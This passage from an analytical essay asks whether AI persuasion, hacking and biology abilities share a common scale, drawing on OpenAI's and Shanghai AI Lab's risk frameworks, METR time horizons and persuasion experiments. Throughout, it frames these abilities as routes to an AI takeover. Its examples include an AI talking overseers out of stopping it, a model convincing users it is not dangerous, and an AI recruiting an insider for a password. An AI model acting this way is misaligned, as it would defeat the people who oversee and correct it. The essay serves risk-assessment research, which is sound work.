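The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, calls things "incommensurable" if no single scale of units can measure them precisely, and "incomparable" if nobody can compare them at all. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, since one option can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of oatmeal, which is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, though nobody can say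 how much better. Joseph Raz used the two words as synonyms, so "incommensurable" is a much stronger claim in his work than in Chang's.

The petition, range and laboratory results are incommensurable in Chang's sense, meaning that they share no unit of measurement. Chang argues that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls a covering value, so whether the results are comparable depends on the question. Asking which result is bigger does not specify a covering value. If the question is instead in which test the AI did more of the work, the range ranks above the laboratory, because the AI did everything on the range and only gave advice in the laboratory. There is still no unit for the difference.

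A comparison must also be made in a respect that applies to both things. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is asking whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Asking whether an AI took over more machines in the petition experiment or on the cyber range would be almost as odd. A claim about the order in which the three abilities will reach their takeover thresholds compares them by how soon each will do so, which is a respect that applies to all three. The lack of a common unit does not by itself make such a claim meaningless.

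## Risk levels and zones as a common scale

AI companies and laboratories describe several levels of danger for persuasion, hacking and biology, and judge which level a model has reached in each. These abilities can share a set of grades without sharing a unit of measurement, just as a school can give a B in both music and chemistry. Because the levels have the same names or colours in every field, they look like a common scale.

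### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, survive and improve itself without human help. Each field had the same four levels:

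| Level | Cyber | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation | Helps no more than textbooks and search engines | Matches a low-quality article | Takes single actions on instruction |
| Medium | Makes attackers markedly more productive, for example twice as fast | Helps experts create a known threat | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Carries out chains of actions and acquires resources |
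| High | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets by itself | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Matches "a country-wide change agent" | Does open-ended research work that brings self-improvement closer |
| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software | Helps anyone create a known threat, or experts a highly dangerous new one | Can "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself in the outside world |

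The table simplifies the definitions, several of which gave more than one way to reach a level. Each level had the same consequences in every field. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. The company called its definitions of medium, high and critical "speculative".

In August 2024, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o rated the model medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The persuasion rating was borderline and came from the model's written arguments, while its spoken ones rated low.

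On this scale persuasion was one level ahead of cyber and biology, but the levels were defined differently in each field. The persuasion levels compared a model's output with human output. The cyber levels described tasks and how well defended the target was, and the CBRN levels mostly described whom the model could help. To reach medium in persuasion, a model only had to argue about as well as an ordinary op-ed, which a system trained on vast amounts of human prose achieves early. To reach medium in cyber, it had to speed up skilled attackers at work such as moving through a network undetected. OpenAI gave no evidence that the two thresholds were equally difficult to reach or equally close to a catastrophe.

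Different people can also rate similar models differently. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi recalled rating GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model of November 2023, on a numerical version of the scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). He gave it roughly 2.1 for cyber, 1.7 for CBRN and 1.5 for persuasion, though decimals suggest more precision than an ordinal scale allows. Persuasion came last, whereas OpenAI put it first for GPT-4o, released about six months later. Persuasion may have overtaken the other two in those months, but more likely thezvi and OpenAI interpreted vague definitions differently.

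### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion left the scale in April 2025, with the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
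- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI kept biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on the list and added AI self-improvement. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which ones they failed. It argued that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

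The second criterion is arguably the hardest for persuasion to meet. A shift on an opinion scale is a poor guide even to whether people will sign a petition, let alone to whether thousands could die. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who defended the decision on similar grounds. The researcher thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

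But the difficulty of measuring persuasion does not explain why OpenAI dropped it from the framework altogether. The new version also created "research categories", partly for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy in these categories, but not persuasion.

thezvi concluded that the fifth criterion was the only technical ground for the exclusion, and accepted part of its logic. If people can repair a harm after it starts, preventing it in advance is less urgent. Persuasion could defeat that plan, however, because the people who would have to repair the harm might no longer want to. A model at the old critical level could talk its users into believing that it was nowhere near critical.

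This objection is weak for an ordinary influence campaign, which journalists and rival campaigners can expose, but much stronger for an AI trying to escape human control, which would most need to persuade the people who could stop it. No experiment has shown a model with anything like that persuasive power. Still, as thezvi pointed out, a preparedness framework is supposed to track abilities long before they become dangerous.

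Other critics spoke to Goldman and Kahn. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion may be very dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to societies under authoritarian rule. Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as AI systems came close to posing it.

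In the same revision, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It kept high and critical. A new model therefore has no persuasion level to compare with its cyber level, which doesn't mean its persuasion risk is low.

### Green, yellow and red

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or release of a red-zone model. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable risk.

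The laboratory tested 18 models on seven kinds of risk. It put all of them in the green zone for cyber and most in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone.

The lines are thresholds on a safety score, on which higher is safer, but the score has different ingredients in each field:

| Test | What raises the safety score | Yellow zone |
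|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Fewer people moving towards the AI's position | Below 0.4 |
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | Fewer challenges solved | Below 0.6 |
| Autonomous attacks (PACEbench) | Fewer attacks completed | Below 0.5 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | More errors by the model | Below 0.413 |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | More errors and more refusals | Below 0.55 |

The troubleshooting line is the average error rate of human experts on two tests. They scored 38.4% and 79.0%, so their error rates were 61.6% and 21.0%, which average 41.3%. A model enters the yellow zone when its error rate is lower than that. Shanghai AI Lab recommended the persuasion and cyber lines as practical thresholds in light of its results, and did not derive them from human performance or an amount of harm.

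The line for hazardous knowledge is set on a score that averages a model's error rates on two knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 87.7% and 91.0% of the knowledge questions correctly, for error rates of 12.3% and 9.0%. If it refused every harmful request, its score would be (12.3 + 9.0 + 100 + 100) / 4, or about 55.3%, which is just inside the green zone. If it refused none, the score would be 5.3%. This is a reasonable way to judge a product that strangers will use, but a poor way to judge an AI pursuing its own plan, because that AI would have no reason to refuse its own requests.

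Two small changes to the lines between the green and yellow zones would have reversed the laboratory's result for the strongest models, putting cyber in yellow and persuasion in green. The best PACEbench score was 0.417, by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which corresponds to a safety score of 0.583. That is green with a line at 0.5, but would be yellow with the 0.6 line that the laboratory used for CyBench. In the persuasion test with human participants, only Claude Sonnet 4 entered the yellow zone, with a success rate of 63.1%. No model would have entered it if the zone had begun at 65% instead of 60%.

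The zone ratings are also less certain than they look. Despite the green ratings, Shanghai AI Lab wrote that it could not rule out that leading models had crossed the yellow lines for cyber. It reported that no model had crossed a red line, but acknowledged that it could not properly assess the red lines for cyber or persuasion with its tests.

### Real and simulated people

In the persuasion test, 8,913 people each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear energy and the use of AI in court decisions. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10, talked for more than five turns with a model that argued against their initial view, and then rated their agreement again. Any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, so going from 3 to 4 counted as much as going from 3 to 9. Success rates ranged from 41.1% for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

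These rates probably overstate the persuasion, because the calculation doesn't subtract any change in a control group. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle on a second rating, and because the model always argued against the initial view, that shift would count as persuasion. Some people also moved away from the model's position, about 28% with Qwen and 15% with Claude Sonnet 4. Subtracting them leaves a net movement of about 13 percentage points for Qwen and 48 for Claude.

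Only one model passed the line with real people, so the finding that most models were in the yellow zone comes largely from a second experiment, in which o4-mini played the person whose mind the other models tried to change. In that experiment, eight of ten models had success rates above 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 93.7%.

Simulated people are cheap and always available, and researchers can expose them to manipulation that would be unethical to try on real people. But manipulation succeeded more often on simulated people, at an average rate of 76%, compared with 51% for real people. Shanghai AI Lab concluded that language models cannot directly replace human participants, though it saw similar trends in both groups and hoped that researchers could correct for the differences.

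That correction would be difficult, because the simulation changes the models' ranking as well as their success rates. Across the nine models in both sets of results, the two success rates correlate at only about 0.5. GPT-4o ranked eighth with real people and second with simulated ones. o4-mini fell from fourth to eighth, perhaps because it was trying to persuade a copy of itself.

The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), relies even more on simulated people, testing the persuasiveness of ten newer models only on other AI. Success rates in the attitude-reversal experiment ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%, which would put all ten models past the old yellow line. It is unclear how many would cross it with real people.

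Liu and colleagues also showed how much these figures depend on the listener. They used records of human behaviour to train two Qwen models to resist persuasion. With the same persuaders, the average shift in opinion fell by about 60% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. A laboratory could therefore move a persuader from yellow to green by testing it on a more resistant simulated listener.

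The cyber scores are no easier to compare over time. The best PACEbench score in the update was 0.335, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, lower than the 0.417 of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score fell even though hacking ability had not declined, because the update had expanded the benchmark to 32 environments and given more weight to attacks on several machines. With the original weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 0.38. The results are also inconsistent. According to the text, no model got past the defended systems, but in the table three models are credited with beating one of them. Without that credit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 0.27.

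### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Other developers were adding persuasion to their scales around the time OpenAI removed it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a warning level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe expected harm.

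A threshold defined by severe harm is closer to what matters than a success rate of 60%, but it is harder to test. Google DeepMind's own manipulation experiments involved only small stakes, so someone still has to judge what the results imply about high-stakes situations.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Manipulation's place on the list had been disputed. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

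Because of the code, OpenAI's official documents cover manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and a Californian law, defines three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Listing the four risks together commits a company to consider all of them but doesn't rank them.

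### From a zone to a takeover

Suppose a model is in yellow for persuasion and green for cyber. It is tempting to infer that the model is nearer to taking over through persuasion. Let *L* be the position of the yellow line in a field, and let *T* and *P* again be the takeover threshold and the model's present position. The remaining distance is

*T* − *P* = (*T* − *L*) − (*P* − *L*)

The zone shows only whether *P* is above or below the warning line, *L*. The inference also requires the distance from *L* to the takeover threshold, *T*, which nobody has measured in either field.

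Two drivers are on separate roads that each end at a cliff. The first road has a warning sign 100 kilometres before the edge, and the second has one only a kilometre before it. The first driver is 10 kilometres past the sign and still has 90 kilometres to go, while the second has not yet reached the sign but is only three kilometres from the edge.

The persuasion line may well be set far below a dangerous level of capability. A model crosses Shanghai AI Lab's persuasion line by getting somewhat more than half of people to move at least one point on a ten-point scale, and the cyber line by completing about half of a weighted set of attacks. Both lines are far short of decisive power, and the scores don't show which is further from it.

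A zone also doesn't show how fast a capability is improving, so it is a poor forecast. In July 2025, none of the models the laboratory tested could finish a chained attack across a small network, and all of them were in the green zone for cyber. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete the whole attack on The Last Ones, though not every time.

Risk levels support a comparison between domains better when they are far apart. Under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, a model rated critical for cyber could break into any software, while a model rated low for CBRN would be no more useful than a textbook. If one model had both ratings, it would be reasonable to think it closer to takeover by hacking than by CBRN weapons. But this would be because of what the two definitions describe, and the same conclusion would follow if the levels had no names. A gap of one level, such as GPT-4o's, gives no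 comparable support.

### Levels as triggers for safeguards

The companies can reply that they never needed the levels to be comparable, because the levels are meant to trigger safeguards. OpenAI explained in 2023 that a rise in any one category would trigger its commitments, since abilities in different fields may improve at different rates. Similarly, a building's smoke detector and flood sensor must each go off early enough for people to respond, but they don't need to measure smoke and water on a common scale.

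This is a good defence of the scales, and it gives a reason not to place the lines at equal distances from takeover. A sensible company would set an earlier line where safeguards take longer to build or harm is harder to reverse. The same level can also call for different measures in different domains. Under the 2025 framework, a high rating in either biology or cyber requires tight security and protection against misuse. If OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, a high rating in cyber also requires protection against the model acting against its developers' wishes.

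For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as high. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions. These precautions did not depend on how persuasive Astra was or how much it could help a biologist.

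The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for connecting tests and safeguards more clearly than the first version did. But it objected that the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It also expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber.

The wording "cannot rule out" is another reason not to treat the levels as a ranking. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not show otherwise. That caution makes sense for a trigger, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one. But it also means that a model can reach a level sooner in a field with poor tests than in a field with good ones, even if it is no more dangerous there.

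## Human performance and task length as a common measure

Companies assign risk levels by comparing a model with descriptions they have written. Other proposals compare the model with people, measuring either the share of skilled people it outperforms or how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. Percentages of people and hours of work seem to apply to every field, so they look like better candidates for a common unit.

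### The share of people an AI surpasses

Morris and colleagues proposed such a scale, called "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most mental work). According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), an AI is "competent" at a task if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th, with "superhuman" above these levels. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explains that Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, so an AI can be a virtuoso and still only advise the person doing the work.

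A percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In that sample, an ordinary security professional would rank near the top in hacking, because most adults can't hack. An ordinary salesperson would rank much lower in persuasion, which everyone practises from childhood. An AI equal to both professionals would therefore seem far better at hacking than at persuasion, so a fair comparison needs a similarly skilled group in each field.

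### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion has the best evidence of this kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

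The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Some were recruited at random from an online survey site, and others qualified through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

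| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

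The researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments, and none reliably exceeded the AI's. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. The estimation method pulls each person's result towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were nominally above the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had equalled the AI. The researchers put the probability that a new recruit to any of these groups would beat the AI at under 0.1%.

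The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Restricted to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An AI seeking power would have no reason to slow down in a text chat. In a phone call, though, speech limits how much either side can say, so the AI might rank no higher than a well-prepared debater.

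In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

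### Hackers and virologists on the same scale

Biology has a percentile too. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions, which counts as "expert" on Morris's scale, and newer models probably rank higher. But nobody has ranked an AI against virologists at the laboratory bench, and a trial in which an AI guided a novice through lab work would rank the two together rather than the AI alone.

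The available comparisons in cyber don't give an AI's percentile among human experts. AISI has timed experts on some of its hacking tasks, but those times measure how long the tasks are, not the share of experts who would do worse than the AI. To rank a model, AISI would need many professionals to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Claude Code outperformed the participants in RAND's trial, but they were novices and people with general technical backgrounds, so its rank among the best hackers remains unknown.

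Persuasion may be ahead on this evidence, because the AI beat every group the researchers could find, including world champions. But its lead over biology is uncertain, because the virology result is from a model about a year older than the newest ones in the persuasion experiments, and a later model might also have beaten every virologist.

### Why a high percentile is not a short distance from takeover

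Even the best human persuaders do not take over countries by persuasion alone. Politicians who rose through oratory also had parties, money and years to build a following. An AI that surpasses every human debater has therefore exceeded a level of skill that has never been enough for a takeover by itself. The same is true for hacking and virology, but the best humans need not be equally far from the takeover threshold in each field. A leading virologist might get much further towards causing mass death than a leading debater would towards ruling a country.

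The scale also cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human, because they all score 100%. A bicycle and a jet aircraft are both faster than any human runner, so they would have the same percentile even though the jet is far faster. Bostrom's standard for a superpower was an ability exceeding that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system could progress from beating the best individual to meeting that standard without any change in its percentile.

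Below 100%, equal steps in rank can be very unequal steps in ability. The persuasion researchers put the standard deviation among elite debaters at about 0.7 points. They estimated this from all the groups combined because they could detect no spread among the debaters alone. If ability is normally distributed, the gap between a median debater and one at the 99th percentile would be only about 1.6 points. Differences in other fields can be far larger. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) mentions that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside professionals on tasks from METR's own code, although knowing the code must have helped. An AI could therefore need only a small improvement to go from average to best in persuasion, but a much larger one to do the same in software.

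A small advantage can still matter when people compete. In Lewis's example of football, the greatest players are only slightly faster or stronger than other professionals but win far more. Similarly, an AI that is 5 points more persuasive per conversation might decide a close election. But the persuasion study notes that rivals may have equally capable AI, and influence could then pass to whoever controls the models and decides which positions they argue for. It also warns that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well. A percentile based on single conversations doesn't measure an AI's ability to hold thousands of them at once, or the difficulty of finding thousands of people willing to talk for 14 minutes.

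### Task length across fields

A scale based on task length doesn't stop at the level of the best human, since some work takes a person years. Cyber already has such a scale, measured in hours, and in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to extend the approach to other fields. For nine existing benchmarks, it obtained or estimated how long people need for the tasks, then used published AI scores to calculate 50% time horizons.

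In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. These figures are now out of date. Lewis puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's software tasks at about 12 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. But the differences between fields remain a problem, because an AI with a long horizon in one field may have a very short one in another.

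METR's list of future experiments included benchmarks for hacking and laboratory protocols, but no test of persuasion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original time-horizon paper, had already cautioned that a horizon always depends on the set of tasks and the skill of the people timed on them.

A horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Video understanding failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this is a poor measure of skill because a question about a long film may concern a single scene.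 On one set of freelance programming jobs, price was an equally poor guide to difficulty.

Even in software, equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time humans take on a task poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of paid work.

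Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while an error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Someone comparing two fields could therefore be reasonably confident about which horizon is doubling faster, provided that both fields have a valid horizon.

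### How long is a persuasion campaign?

The campaign in the earlier example needs 100,000 extra signatures and about 508,000 conversations to get them. At seven minutes each, the conversations would take a person about 59,000 hours, or 30 working years. But METR would not count this as a 30-year task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of an AI could share the work. By that rule, the campaign is mostly a repeated seven-minute task that AI models can already do. Planning the campaign would be a longer task, but researchers have not measured how well an AI does it.

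Recruiting a single insider is harder to split up. Suppose a recruiter talks to an engineer for an hour a week and gets a password after a year. That is 52 hours of work spread over 12 months. METR asks the people it times to finish as quickly as they can, but a recruiter who squeezed all 52 conversations into one week would probably alarm the engineer. The length also depends on the engineer's choices. The same recruiter might persuade a resentful engineer in an afternoon and never persuade a loyal one. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) lists the absence of interaction with other agents among the features of METR's tasks, whereas persuasion consists almost entirely of such interaction.

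Laboratory work has a similar problem with waiting. If a procedure takes 20 minutes of handling and then three days for cells to grow, its length could be counted as 20 minutes or 72 hours. Participants in the Active Site trial had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, and few finished, so any estimate of task length depends heavily on how failures are counted. For a set of computer tasks that people completed 72% of the time, METR divided the time taken by 0.72 to allow for the added difficulty. Of the 76 novices in the trial who had only the internet, 5 finished, so the same correction would multiply 156 hours by about 15, to nearly 2,400 hours. Timing skilled virologists would give a much shorter figure, but whether to include the waiting would still be a matter of convention.

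Waiting time matters for takeover as well as for measurement, because two projects with the same number of working hours could give the rest of the world very different amounts of time to respond. METR notes that AI agents usually finish software tasks several times faster than people do, so an attack that would take an expert 20 hours may be over before defenders can organize a response. But an AI can't make cells grow faster by thinking faster, and its helper may lose interest or attract attention during the weeks of waiting. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robotics either.

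Measuring long horizons is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Fifty tasks of a full working year each would take about 200,000 hours. Most software tasks have an answer that a computer can check, but other tasks depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR included such tasks, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing whom to recruit, or deciding why an experiment failed, is closer to these judgement tasks than to programming.

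### Scales fitted across many benchmarks

Another approach calculates difficulty from successes and failures instead of from how long tasks take humans. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who took different exams, estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Someone who correctly answers a question that most others miss gets more credit than someone who correctly answers an easy one.

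The research group Epoch AI applied this idea to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of its Epoch Capabilities Index. As Lewis sets out the formula, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the first is 3 units more capable. Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the links between them. About 200 models' scores on some 50 benchmarks go in, with many gaps, and the calculation gives one capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark.

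The index's zero and unit are conventions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. By itself this would be harmless, as it is for Celsius. Lewis's more serious objection is that the gaps between models depend on the assumed curve. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and change those gaps. If each benchmark may have its own curve shape, the data establish only the order of the models, which makes the index an ordinal scale. The broad trend would hold under many of these changes, but a claim that one jump was twice as large as another might not.

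### Adding persuasion to the scale

The benchmarks in Epoch's index cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts by itself over many steps), knowledge and writing. None tests persuasion, and it is risky to assume that persuasion improves at the same pace. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other tasks.

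Persuasion could in principle be included by treating each attempt to win over an opponent as a test question, with the listener's resistance as its difficulty. In the experiments against human persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. With *a* = 1, the formula would place the AI between 0.6 and 1.1 units above the human groups. But a person who has heard the arguments once is a different test for the next model, while a benchmark question stays the same for every model. Each model would therefore need a large supply of new listeners, and simulated listeners give different rankings from real ones.

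Including persuasion in the index would also not settle which ability is ahead. The index gives each model a single number, so it can rank GPT-5 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not GPT-5's persuasion above its hacking. It works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If persuasion and hacking improve at different times, averaging them into one number hides which improved first.

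Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure abilities separately. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand that a task makes, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 benchmark questions. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers used the answers of 15 language models to estimate a profile of abilities for each. If a task demands 4 in an ability and the model has only 2, the profile predicts failure and identifies the reason.

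This is the most promising of the fitted scales for comparing the three routes, because tasks from different fields can draw on the same abilities. Its predictions also held up better than those of rival methods on benchmarks not used to fit them. The scale for understanding other minds covers part of what a persuader needs, though predicting what someone will do is easier to test than changing it. Zhou and colleagues designed the system so that others could add scales, including for traits that affect safety. A persuasion rubric might range from convincing a sympathetic stranger to sign a petition to getting a wary official to betray an employer. Researchers would still need results at the upper levels to check that the rubric matched real difficulty, and ethical limits rule out most of those experiments.

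The takeover threshold is even harder to place on any fitted scale. Results show roughly how difficult a test is when some models pass and others fail, but if every model has failed or none has tried, the data can't show how far the test's difficulty exceeds the best model's ability. No AI has taken over by persuasion, hacking or a pathogen, so the data can't place the threshold for any of the three routes.

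## Expected harm and cost as a common unit

The scales discussed so far rate an AI's abilities. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, risk analysts instead estimate how much harm an activity is likely to cause, and some researchers want to do the same for AI. A hacked bank and an epidemic have little in common, but analysts can express the losses from both in money or lives. The usual formula is

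expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI can increase expected harm by attracting new attackers or letting each one attack more often, by making each attempt more likely to work, or by helping a successful attacker do more damage. The harm AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a country faces one kind of online fraud and one deadly pathogen. All the numbers here are invented.

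| | Fraud without AI | Fraud with AI | Pathogen without AI | Pathogen with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | 10,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $18 million | 10 deaths | 40 deaths |

AI adds $13 million a year in fraud losses. Each of the three changes is at most a doubling, but together they multiply the losses by 3.6. AI also adds 30 expected deaths a year from the pathogen. To compare the two increases, we have to put a price on a death. At $10 million each, the 30 deaths count as $300 million, about 23 times the added fraud. The exact price hardly affects the ranking, because the pathogen comes first at any price above about $430,000 per death.

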